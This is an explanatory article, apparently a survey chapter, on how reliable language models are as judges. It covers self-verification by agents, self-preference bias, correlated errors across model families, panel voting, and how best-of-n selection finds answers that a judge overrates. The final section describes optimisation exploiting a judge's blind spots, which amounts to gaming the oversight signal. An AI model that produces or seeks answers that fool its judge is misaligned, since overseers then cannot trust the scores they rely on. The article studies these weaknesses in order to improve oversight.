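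The errors that Gemini couldn't fix may have been harder for any judge to detect. The judge also had to choose between two texts, which is easier in some ways than deciding whether to accept one. Another comparison suggests that a stronger judge helps only if it can detect what the generator missed. When Qwen3-8B judged its own revisions, it chose the corrected one 67.6% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly on 80.8% of the same pairs. But on revisions that Gemini 3 Flash had written, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right only 54.6% of the time, almost the same as Flash's own 54.4%.

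Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, found a weaker link between answering and judging. They had 11 models judge answers written by three others. They adjusted for whether the judged answer was right, because the other models were also more likely to be right on questions the judge could answer, and a lenient judge does well when most answers are right. All 11 judges were lenient, accepting a share of answers 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were right. Before the adjustment, the judges seemed far better on questions they could answer themselves. After it, the correlation between answering a question correctly and judging it correctly was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 comparisons and never exceeded 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match. So a developer can't assume that a model will judge an answer well just because it can answer the question, or badly just because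 it can't.

### Frontier models that can test their own work

Most of these experiments used small models, and the judges could only look at the answer. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten AI agents, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, that could also run programs and inspect the results. The agents worked on 89 computer tasks, such as completing a proof so that a proof checker would accept it. Luo and colleagues ran the official tests on each agent's first complete solution to a task, then compared the results with what the agent's own first round of checks had shown.

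| | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| First solutions that were right | 49% | 49% |
| Wrong first solutions in which the agent's checks exposed an error | 50% | 58% |
| Chance that a solution was right if the checks found no error | 64% | 67% |
| Chance that a solution was right if the checks exposed an error | 13% | 15% |
| Exposed errors that the agent went on to fix | 75% | 71% |
| Final solutions that were right | 79% | 78% |

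The agents checked their solutions almost every time, and their checks produced new data, since running a program can reveal an error that nobody would notice by reading it. But a clean result had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.8 for GPT-5.5 and 2.1 for Opus 4.8. A check that exposed an error was much stronger evidence, and it gave the agent something specific to fix. This helps explain how accuracy could rise by almost 30 points even though a clean result was weak evidence.

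The clean results may have been weak evidence partly because the agents chose their own tests. An agent that misunderstands a task can write a program that does the wrong thing and a test that expects the wrong thing. The official tests weren't based on that misunderstanding.

Only 12% of first solutions from Qwen3.5-9B, the weakest agent, were right, but its checks exposed errors in 70% of the wrong ones, a larger share than GPT-5.5 caught of its own. Qwen3.5-9B probably made many obvious mistakes, such as programs that failed to run, whereas GPT-5.5's mistakes were harder to find. A judge with a higher false acceptance rate on its own errors is therefore not necessarily a worse judge, because the rate depends on which errors it makes.

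These percentages are approximate because Luo and colleagues had three language models read the records and decide what each check had shown. On 20 records reviewed by people, the three models' labels were completely right between 77% and 87% of the time. The models also counted an error as exposed if it was visible in the output, even when the agent didn't notice it at first, so the agents may have missed more errors than the table suggests.

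GPT-5.5 judged its own work much more strictly in QED than on the computer tasks. In QED, it rejected 92% of the candidate proofs, and all the proofs it accepted held up. On the computer tasks, it found nothing wrong with about half of its incorrect solutions. The difference could come from the tasks, the instructions or the kinds of errors, and neither study can separate these explanations.

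## Do model judges favour their own writing or only better writing?

Developers also ask models to score or compare texts that have no answer key, such as summaries, advice and stories. Self-preference is a model judge's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than an outside standard justifies.

But a judge that rates its own text highly may be right. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-72B compare its own replies to users' requests with those of Llama-3.1-70B. Qwen preferred its own replies 52.3% of the time. On the same pairs, Llama preferred Qwen's replies 50.0% of the time, and a panel of three other models preferred them 54.5% of the time. Qwen looks biased when compared with Llama, but by the panel's standard it rated its own replies slightly too low.

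Chen, Wang and colleagues express the problem in a formula:

P(judge prefers its own text) = σ(δ + b)

Here δ is how much better the judge's own text is, b is the judge's bias towards it, and σ converts their sum into a probability, which is 50% when the sum is zero. An unbiased judge whose texts deserve to win 70% of the time and a biased judge whose texts deserve to win 50% of the time could both prefer their own texts 70% of the time. To isolate the bias, the researchers take the rate at which a judge prefers its own text and subtract σ(δ), the rate at which an unbiased judge would prefer it. They estimate σ(δ) from the panel's votes, which they call gold judgments. These votes are a rough standard, since the panel agreed with people on only 74% of the 100 pairs that both judged.

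### Do judges recognise their own writing?

An early explanation for self-preference was that models recognise what they have written. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested this on news summaries written by GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and people. They showed each model one of its own summaries beside one by another model or a person, and asked which was better and, separately, which it had written. They asked each question twice, swapping the order of the summaries, because the order often changed the models' answers. Llama 2 reversed its preference 89% of the time.

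GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from the others 73.5% of the time. All three models tended to prefer their own summaries. When two models judged the same pairs, the average probabilities they gave to their own summaries totalled more than 100%, so the models could not both be right.

Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, using 500 articles. Accuracy rose above 90%, and the better a model was at recognising its summaries, the more it preferred them. The relationship was close to linear, and it also held for models trained instead on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels.

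Judges slightly preferred the summaries the models wrote before the training to those they wrote after it. The researchers checked this because better summaries would be both easier to recognise and more deserving of a high score. In another test, they labelled each summary with the name of the model that wrote it, then swapped the labels. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each switched to preferring the summary falsely labelled as its own. The swap had no clear effect on the other set, or for Llama 2.

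Panickssery and colleagues acknowledged that this doesn't prove that recognition causes self-preference. The phrasing of a summary could make it easier for a model to recognise and also raise the score the model gives it, without either effect causing the other.

### When the judge's own answer is wrong

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) needed no panel because it used mathematics problems, factual questions and programming tasks with checkable answers. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others. When exactly one of the two answers was right, the researchers could tell whether a judge was justified in preferring its own.

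Strong models were usually justified in preferring their own answers. On the mathematics problems, when Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer in such a pair, that answer was right almost 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still preferred its own 86% of the time.

These two figures are compatible because a strong model is rarely wrong. Suppose a judge compares 1,000 pairs in which exactly one answer is right, and its own answer is the right one in 950 of them. If it prefers its own answer in all 950 and in 43 of the other 50, its preference is justified in 950 of 993 cases, or 95.7%. Anyone who knew the model's record would already have been 95% confident in its answer, so the judge's preference adds less than one percentage point. The judge prefers its own answer 100% of the time when that answer is right and 86% of the time when it is wrong, which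 gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.16.

The two studies seem to disagree about larger models. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that stronger models were more likely to prefer their own answers when those answers were wrong. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that self-preference was 41.7 points for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and only 2.1 points for one with 14 billion. This is partly because Chen, Wang and colleagues averaged over all replies, including the many cases where the model's own reply was better.

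The small model's score may also have little to do with favouritism. A judge that chose at random, without regard to the text, would pick its own reply half the time. If its replies deserved to win only 8% of the time, this measure would still give it 42 points of self-preference.

### Bias or a bad judge?

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) that much of the earlier evidence has this problem. A judge that got a question wrong may not be able to tell which answer is better, so it may vote at random or for the wrong answer, no matter who wrote it. Studies that look only at questions the judge got wrong would count many of these votes as self-preference.

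They solve this by also testing the judge with a stand-in for its own answer. First the judge compares its own wrong answer with a better answer from another model. Then it compares the same better answer with the stand-in, a wrong answer from a third model. The researchers measure self-preference as the probability that the judge votes for its own wrong answer minus the probability that it votes for the stand-in. For open-ended tasks, where answers aren't simply right or wrong, the stand-in is a text that other models judged worse than the better one, as they did the judge's own text.

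They applied this test to four earlier studies, including the three described above, with 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons. The table shows some of the results. The figures for stand-ins follow from the other two columns.

| Judge and task | Votes for its own worse answer | Votes for a stand-in's worse answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, users' requests | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 points |
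| Llama-3.1-8B, factual questions | 35.5% | 35.2% | 0.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, factual questions | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B, factual questions | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 points |

The half-billion-parameter Qwen model does seem to have voted at random. On average, the votes for stand-ins accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the earlier methods measured. About 51% of the earlier findings remained statistically significant, but many of those effects must have been much smaller than first reported. In 44% of the experiments, the judge showed no self-preference or was less likely to vote for its own worse answer than for a stand-in's.

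The test also changed which models looked most biased. On programming tasks, Qwen2.5-72B had one of the lowest bias scores before the correction and the highest after it. Chen, Wei and colleagues had reported that judges favoured their own wrong answers less if they reasoned at length before voting. With stand-ins, reasoning did not consistently reduce this bias, and it seemed to increase self-preference in the Qwen models.

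A stand-in summary from another model might still be better than GPT-4's own, because the researchers required only that both lose to the same alternative. This could explain some of the negative results for summaries, where GPT-5 decided which ones were worse. For questions with definite answers, Roytburg and colleagues also tried using only stand-ins that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and got similar but less precise results. Some of the largest differences are based on few examples. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, made only 20 usable mistakes on the mathematics problems.

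The subtraction may also hide a judge's preference for its own style. If a stand-in comes from the judge's own model family, it may be written in a similar style. A judge that favours this style would then vote for both wrong answers, and the test would show no self-preference even though style had influenced both votes.

A judge's approval may be poor evidence even where the test finds no favouritism. Llama-3.1-8B voted for the wrong answer about 35% of the time, whether or not it had written that answer.

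### Evidence that some self-preference is real

Random voting can't explain the results in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026). Eight recent models answered 620 questions that doctors had asked at work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model had written each one. The researchers compared each judge's ranking of its own answer with the other seven judges' rankings of it, so the quality of the answer could not affect the comparison.

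All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. The effect was largest for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The published results imply that it gave its own answers an average rank of about 1.7, while the other judges gave them an average rank of about 4.7. Random ranking would give an average of 4.5.

The smallest effect is less convincing. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers only 0.32 places higher than the other models did. Those answers were the lowest-ranked of all, so any randomness in its rankings would tend to move them up towards the middle.

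Ansari and colleagues also show that whether a judge seems to favour its own answers can depend on the measure. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower (out of five) than the other judges did, yet it ranked them above 94% of the competing answers. A judge's general strictness affects its scores but not its rankings, which only compare answers with one another. Neither measure can establish whether Terra or the other judges were right about the medicine, because doctors had not finished reviewing the answers.

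When the researchers repeated the test on 200 questions with each answer's author named, the average effect fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. So judges don't need to be told which answer is theirs to favour it.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead looked for pairs of equally good texts. Twenty models replied to 100 requests, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every reply out of ten. The researchers treated two replies as equally good if their average scores were within a quarter of a point. Three experts who grouped replies by quality agreed with this method on 79.8% of pairs, although the researchers had chosen difficult cases.

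Each of the twenty models then chose between its own reply and an equally good one from another model, with the pair shown in both orders. The researchers counted a preference only if the model made the same choice both times. As a baseline, they measured how often the model consistently chose a given reply when it had written neither. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own reply in 74.1% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%. Eight models favoured their own replies, nine favoured other models' replies, and three showed no clear preference either way.

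Subtracting the baseline does not always remove a judge's general preferences for length or style, although Yang and colleagues say it does. Suppose a judge prefers long replies and also writes unusually long ones. It will often choose its own reply, but the baseline comes from other models' replies, which are usually shorter. The difference will look like self-preference even if the judge would favour an equally long reply from any other source. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, judges ranked an answer twice as long 1.31 places higher on average.

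In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested whether judges still favour their own outputs when the criteria are precise. The judges decided whether a text met specific requirements, such as containing no commas, or whether a program would pass a particular test. Software could check the right answer in every case. The researchers divided the rate at which each judge wrongly accepted its own failures by the average rate at which it wrongly accepted failures by models from other families. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

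On the programming tests, this ratio was about 20 for GPT-5 and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a judge accepted 1% of failing programs written by unrelated models, a ratio of 20 would mean that it accepted 20% of its own failing programs. If it also accepted 97% of working programs in both cases, its approval would have a likelihood ratio of 97 for the other models' programs and about 5 for its own. GPT-5 was 97% accurate overall, so a judge can be very accurate in general and still be much less useful for checking its own work.

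Pombal and colleagues sorted the programs by how difficult the judges found them to assess, to check whether the strong models' failures were just harder to spot. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups. The ratio for GPT-oss-120B, another OpenAI model, was 6.0 overall but only 1.1 in the hardest group, so difficulty may explain much of its apparent preference. On simple writing requirements such as avoiding commas, the ratio was clearly above 1 for only two of the twelve judges.

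On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with less objective criteria, GPT-5 overrated its own answers by 4 to 5 points out of 100, after the researchers adjusted for its general leniency. The small model Gemma 3 4B overrated its own by almost 11. Some Llama judges were less likely to overrate their own answers than those of other model families. But the reference ratings came from a majority vote of five models, so these figures are less certain than those from the programming tests.

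### Its own writing or its family's?

*CSWBench* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares model judges' scores with human scores. Twelve models wrote stories in Chinese in which characters sometimes switch to English. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged the stories without being told which model had written them, and three people scored a sample of 180 short stories and 144 longer ones. The researchers subtracted the average human score from each judge's score to see which stories the judge overrated.

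On a 20-point scale, GPT-5.6 Sol overrated its own short stories by 0.45 points more than stories from other model families. It overrated stories by GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, which are from the same family as Sol, by 0.52 points more than those from other families. The two figures are too close to tell apart, especially as the sample contained only 15 stories by Sol.

If Sol favoured stories because it recognised them as its own, we would expect stories by other models in its family to benefit less, unless it often mistook them for its own. A preference for features that the whole family shares explains the result more simply. An earlier study similarly found that judges favoured models that behaved like them, according to *Who Judges Matters* (2026). Ansari and colleagues also found that judges favoured their family's answers by 1.27 places, but that average includes each judge's own answers,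 so it can't separate a preference for those from a preference for the rest of the family's.

The effect in the stories was limited. Jiang and colleagues found no clear sign of it in the longer stories or when DeepSeek was the judge. Leaving out GPT judges' scores for GPT models' stories did not change the ranking of the twelve models.

Researchers don't yet agree on which shared features matter. Ansari and colleagues cite Wataoka and colleagues, who found that judges favour texts with low perplexity, meaning the judge can easily predict their words. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was less closely related to perplexity than to length and to how well a judge could recognise its own texts.

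### Different causes need different remedies

A judge may overrate a text because it can't assess the content or because it favours the style. A judge that can't tell whether a proof is valid needs more knowledge, a reference answer or a way to test the proof. Rewriting the proof in another style won't supply any of these.

Rewriting replies can reduce self-preference when style is the cause. Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' replies in the same lively style, with little change to their content. Self-preference fell from 18.7 points to 7.2 for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 3.3 to 1.4 for Llama-3.1-70B. Yang and colleagues reduced it by an average of 31.5% by making the judge choose the better reply separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then taking the majority. This makes it harder for one attractive feature to decide the comparison. Hiding the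 authors' names is easier, but the judges in the medical study showed strong self-preference even without names.

A developer can check whether her judge misses mistakes in general or her generator's mistakes in particular by giving it wrong answers from the generator and similar wrong answers from unrelated models, as the medical-image study did. If the judge accepts both equally often, she needs a more capable judge. If it accepts the generator's mistakes more often, she can have another model rewrite the answers in a different style and see whether the difference shrinks.

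## Do judges from different companies make independent errors?

If a judge shares the generator's mistakes, a judge from another company or a panel of judges from several may catch them, but only if different companies' models make different mistakes.

### How often do models make the same mistake?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly using answers from two public leaderboards. On one leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, the average pair chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On the other leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

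Some of the models that matched most closely were obviously related, such as two versions of Meta's Llama. But a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

Kim and colleagues then estimated how much each feature of a pair of models contributed to matching errors. On the first leaderboard, coming from the same company raised the rate of matching errors by 2.2 percentage points. Accuracy had a larger effect. The rate was 13.5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation above average in accuracy than when both were average. On the second leaderboard, sharing a company added 6.6 points, sharing an architecture added 7.6, and high accuracy added about 5. So a developer who switches to another company's best model may gain some independence by changing companies but lose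 some because the new judge is more accurate.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same pattern with a different measure. Two accurate models agree often just because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement we would expect if their errors were independent:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

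Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and both would choose the same wrong option on another 1.3%, so they would agree on 65.3% by chance. If they give the same answer on 80%, they agree 14.7 points more than chance, out of a possible 34.7, so their similarity is 0.42. Independent models would score 0. The full measure, called CAPA, uses the probability each model assigns to every option instead of only its top choice.

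Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty probably isn't the main reason for this trend.

Part of this pattern may come from the tests. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people would also choose the same wrong option more often than chance. Answer keys can also be wrong, and *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports mistakes in the key for MMLU-Pro, one of the two question sets that Goel and colleagues used. When the key is wrong, two models that both choose the right option appear to share an error. This distorts the results most for accurate models. If 3% of the keys were wrong, they could account for 3 of every 40 apparent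 errors by a model that scores 60%, but 3 of every 10 by a model that scores 90%.

### What shared mistakes do to verdicts

Kim and colleagues also used the most accurate model from each company as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key. Every judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It overrated models from its own company the most. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had got wrong.

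In the study by Goel and colleagues, nine judges graded free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong without seeing a reference answer. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

All nine judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own. After the researchers adjusted for the accuracy of the model being judged, the correlation between similarity and score ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. Some leaderboards leave the judge's own model out of the ranking to avoid self-preference, but this doesn't remove the judge's bias toward other models that resemble it.

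### How many votes is a panel worth?

The mathematical case for panels goes back to 1785, when the French mathematician Condorcet published the first jury theorem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, the theorem concerns a majority vote between two options and assumes that the voters are competent and independent. If each judge is right 70% of the time, a majority of three independent judges is right 78% of the time, a majority of nine 90% and a majority of 25 about 98%. But on questions that mislead most judges, a larger panel does worse. If each judge has a 30% chance of being right, a majority of nine is right 10% of the time.

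In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue that voters' competence and independence are in fundamental tension. Language models seem to illustrate this, since the more accurate ones share more of their errors.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much this costs a panel of judges, using a formula from the statistician Leslie Kish's work on surveys:

effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

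If k judges make independent errors, the average of those errors has 1/k of the variance of a single error. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, the variance is instead (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k of a single error's. The panel is then equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges. This number falls from k when the errors are uncorrelated to one when they are perfectly correlated. However many judges a developer adds, it can't exceed 1/ρ.

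Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong if it disagreed with the most common human label. The average correlation was 0.391, so the panel was worth:

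9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes

More judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6.

The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 67.5% for the average judge and 71.8% for the best one. Kohli calculated that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. The calculation allowed for some pairs being harder than others by sorting them into three levels of difficulty based on how much humans disagreed. Shared difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap, or 13.5% with ten levels. The true share could be larger, because a pair can be hard for models for reasons that human disagreement doesn't show.

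All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and that answer was wrong on 9.1% of them. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 0.02% of the unanimous answers would have been wrong. Unanimity was still informative, since the majority was right 90.9% of the time when all the judges agreed and 63.1% when any dissented.

Kohli tried counting the votes differently, by weighting judges by their accuracy and by estimating each judge's typical errors, but the reliable methods closed at most 11% of the gap. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the correlation of their errors to 0.456.

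### When does a panel beat its best judge?

Kohli's panel barely matched its best member, but another panel worth about as many independent votes did better. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) had seven models from different companies check product listings, for example whether the text supports the claim that a laptop stand is silver. They gave each model three different prompts, which made 21 judges. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so the panel was worth about 2.6 independent votes. Its majority vote was right 95.2% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge.

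This comparison favours the panel because the panel's votes helped determine which labels counted as correct. Each listing came with a label from the process that generated it. If the panel's majority agreed with that label, Scarinci and colleagues accepted it without human review, as they did for 88.9% of the listings. A single judge that disagreed with the majority on one of these listings counted as wrong even if it was right.

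To see how much this mattered, an expert checked 400 of the accepted labels and rejected 12, from which the researchers estimated that about 2.1% of all final labels were wrong. The panel's 3.1-point lead would disappear only if the best single judge had been right on roughly three-quarters of the mislabeled listings. That seems unlikely, so the lead is probably real but smaller than 3.1 points. The expert also found no mistakes among 100 labels that all 21 judges had agreed on. Unanimity may be better evidence here than in Kohli's test because the answer is usually in the listing.

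Models that answer questions together have had less success. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a vote among 12 models on medical questions was right 88.0% of the time, compared with 88.3% for the best single model. The best possible committee, chosen in hindsight, reached only 89.4%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best model, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

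The effective number of votes can't tell a developer which of these results to expect. It describes how much averaged errors vary, but a majority vote isn't an average, and its accuracy also depends on how errors fall across the whole panel. Suppose two panels of three judges each answer four questions:

| Question | Judges wrong in panel A | Judges wrong in panel B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | All three |
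| 2 | First and second | First |
| 3 | First and third | Second |
| 4 | Second and third | Third |

In both panels, every judge is wrong on half the questions, and the errors of any two judges are uncorrelated. Under the formula, each panel is therefore worth three votes. But panel A's majority is right on one question out of four, while panel B's is right on three. Only panel B has a question that all its judges get wrong.

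Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often every model fails at once. When 67 models from 21 developers tried 330 mathematics problems, all of them failed on 17 (5.2%), while the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. The exact gap is uncertain because so few problems are involved. Still, no method of voting on or choosing among these models' answers could have solved those 17.

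### Debatable labels and older models

Some of the errors in Kohli's test may not be errors. If 45 people choose one label and 40 choose another, nine judges that all choose the second count as making the same mistake, though the answer is debatable. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, but the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% agreed. On RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two responses and the right choice is fixed in advance, it was worth 1.99.

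Kohli also estimated that ten human labels were worth 5.8 independent votes on the original test, which makes people look much more independent than models. However, Kohli simulated the ten annotators by drawing labels at random from the hundred that each pair had received. Their errors could therefore be correlated only through the difficulty of the pair, whereas real annotators may also share habits.

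Judges may make the same errors for reasons other than shared training. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, a different kind of judge. The paper lists shared training, overly literal reading and the human raters' unstated conventions as possible causes, but its data can't separate them.

Several of Kohli's judges were old models by 2026. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) repeated the test with 32 models from ten companies, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The table compares the two panels on the same three sets of questions.

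| Questions | Kohli's nine judges | Li, Yu and Li's 32 judges |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | 2.18 votes | 1.97 votes |
| SNLI (the same task with other sentences) | 2.35 votes | 2.23 votes |
| AlphaNLI (which explanation is more plausible?) | 2.48 votes | 2.00 votes |

On MNLI, the larger panel's result implies an average correlation of 0.49, up from 0.39. The larger panel included several versions of some models, such as four of Moonshot's Kimi, so the increase doesn't prove that newer models are more alike. But there is no sign that they are more independent. Stronger models are now available, and the result could be different for them.

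Li and colleagues also used a measure that doesn't treat the most common human label as the only right answer. If 60 out of 100 people call a pair neutral, a perfect panel would give 60% of its votes to "neutral". The 32 judges matched the human percentages as closely as 2.3 randomly chosen people would on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. The researchers estimate that an unlimited number of similar judges would raise the MNLI figure only to 2.4.

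### How much does a different company help?

Several of these studies compared the correlation of errors within and between model families. The last two columns of the table show how many votes two judges would be worth at each correlation, calculated with the formula.

| Study | Correlation within a family | Correlation between families | Two judges from one family | Two judges from different families |
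|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 0.44 | 0.39 | 1.39 votes | 1.44 votes |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 | 1.31 votes | 1.37 votes |
| Chen, MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 0.38 | 1.43 votes | 1.45 votes |
| Scarinci and colleagues, product listings | 0.53 | 0.34 | 1.31 votes | 1.49 votes |

The difference is largest in the last row because Scarinci and colleagues used only one model from each family, so their "family" pairs are the same model with different prompts. They found that three models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time on average, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts. Using different models from the same company might have achieved some of this gain.

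For the hypothetical generator that gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, approval from one unrelated judge raised confidence from 70% to 91%. If a second judge with the same acceptance rates made independent errors, its approval would raise confidence to 98%. If the two judges' errors were instead as correlated as those of judges from different families in Kohli's panel, on both right and wrong answers, confidence would rise to 95.1%. With the correlation Kohli found within families, it would rise to 94.8%. The second judge is useful in either case, but whether it comes from the same company as the first makes little difference.

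A judge's company seems to matter more when a developer is choosing a judge for a particular generator. The medical models accepted their own mistakes more readily than one another's, and Lu and colleagues found that checks by models from other families produced the largest gains.

Company names are a poor guide to which judges will make different errors. The most strongly correlated pair in Kohli's panel was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the panel's worth fell from 2.18 votes to 1.93, partly because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard pairs. Li and colleagues found that panels with at most one judge per family scored no more than 2% higher than random panels of nine on a related measure of diversity. *AURA-Eval* (2026) found somewhat more benefit from mixing companies. Its two most accurate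 three-judge panels each combined models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though it compared only ten panels on 243 examples.

Choosing judges by their measured errors works better. Li and colleagues began with the seven most accurate judges on SNLI, whose majority was right 85.9% of the time. They replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate of all 32 judges, and Qwen3.8-max, the fourth most accurate, with Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, which ranked 30th and last. The majority's accuracy rose to 87.0% because the weaker judges made different mistakes. The gain might be smaller on new questions, since they chose and tested the panel on the same ones. In forecasting, *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) found that Grok 4 was the hardest model to replace in the best combination, although it was the third most accurate alone.

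A developer can also ask the other models to solve the problem themselves instead of judging a proposed answer. A judge that can only accept or reject an answer has just one way to be wrong, so all the judges that miss an error cast the same vote. When models solve the problem themselves, their wrong answers may differ while their right answers match.

Ning Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, tested this on 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. Qwen3-235B wrote twelve solutions to each problem, and Liu compared ways of choosing one. Qwen's most common answer was right 36.7% of the time, and the solution chosen using one model's scores was right 30.0% of the time. In the best method, four models from different companies, including Qwen, each solved the problem once without seeing the twelve solutions, and Liu then chose the answer most of them gave. That answer was right 56.7% of the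 time, the highest score possible with those solutions. Some of the gain may have come from models that were better at mathematics than Qwen. But in a comparison of models with similar accuracy, four different models still did better than 32 attempts by one.

The advantage was much smaller on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The panel beat Qwen's most common answer there by 2.6 points, which could be due to chance. All the models gave the same wrong answer on 3.0% of those questions and on 14.3% of MMLU-Pro, but on none of the competition problems. Ning Liu attributes the MMLU-Pro figure to the test's multiple-choice format, which makes models more likely to give the same wrong answer. Mistakes in the test's answer key may also contribute.

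## What happens when answers are chosen or trained to please the judge?

Many pipelines use the judge's scores to choose one answer from several or to train the generator, as well as to check finished answers. If a developer then cites a high score as evidence for the answer, she uses the score twice. This is the closest match to what philosophers of science call double-counting, because the score helped select the answer it is supposed to support. It can mislead her even if the judge has nothing in common with the generator, because a pipeline that searches for high scores will also find answers that the judge overrates.

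### Choosing the best of many answers

Suppose that of every 100 answers a generator writes, 50 are right, and the judge gives each of those 9 out of 10. Another 49 are wrong and get 3. The remaining answer is also wrong, but it has a flaw that the judge scores as a strength, so it gets 10.

If the developer tests this judge on randomly picked answers, it will look excellent. Every right answer scores 9 or more, and only one in 50 wrong answers does. A score of 9 or more therefore has a likelihood ratio of 50 and raises confidence that an answer is right from 50% to 98%.

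Now she has the generator write several independent answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest score. If any of the answers are flawed, a flawed one gets the highest score. The chance that at least one of n answers is flawed is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Answers per question | Chosen answer has the flaw | Chosen answer is right | Average score of chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50% | 6.1 |
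| 6 | 6% | 93% | 9.0 |
| 10 | 10% | 90% | 9.1 |
| 100 | 63% | 37% | 9.6 |

Choosing among six answers helps a lot, but choosing among 100 gives worse results than using no judge, even though the average score rises with each row of the table. With 100 answers, the winner is almost certain to score 9 or more, so a developer who still trusted the 98% figure would be about 60 percentage points too confident.

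Her test measured the judge correctly, but on answers that nobody had selected. At least one of the 100 answers was bound to score well, so the winner's high score is almost no evidence that that answer is right. The researcher who reported the most striking of 20 comparisons made a similar mistake.

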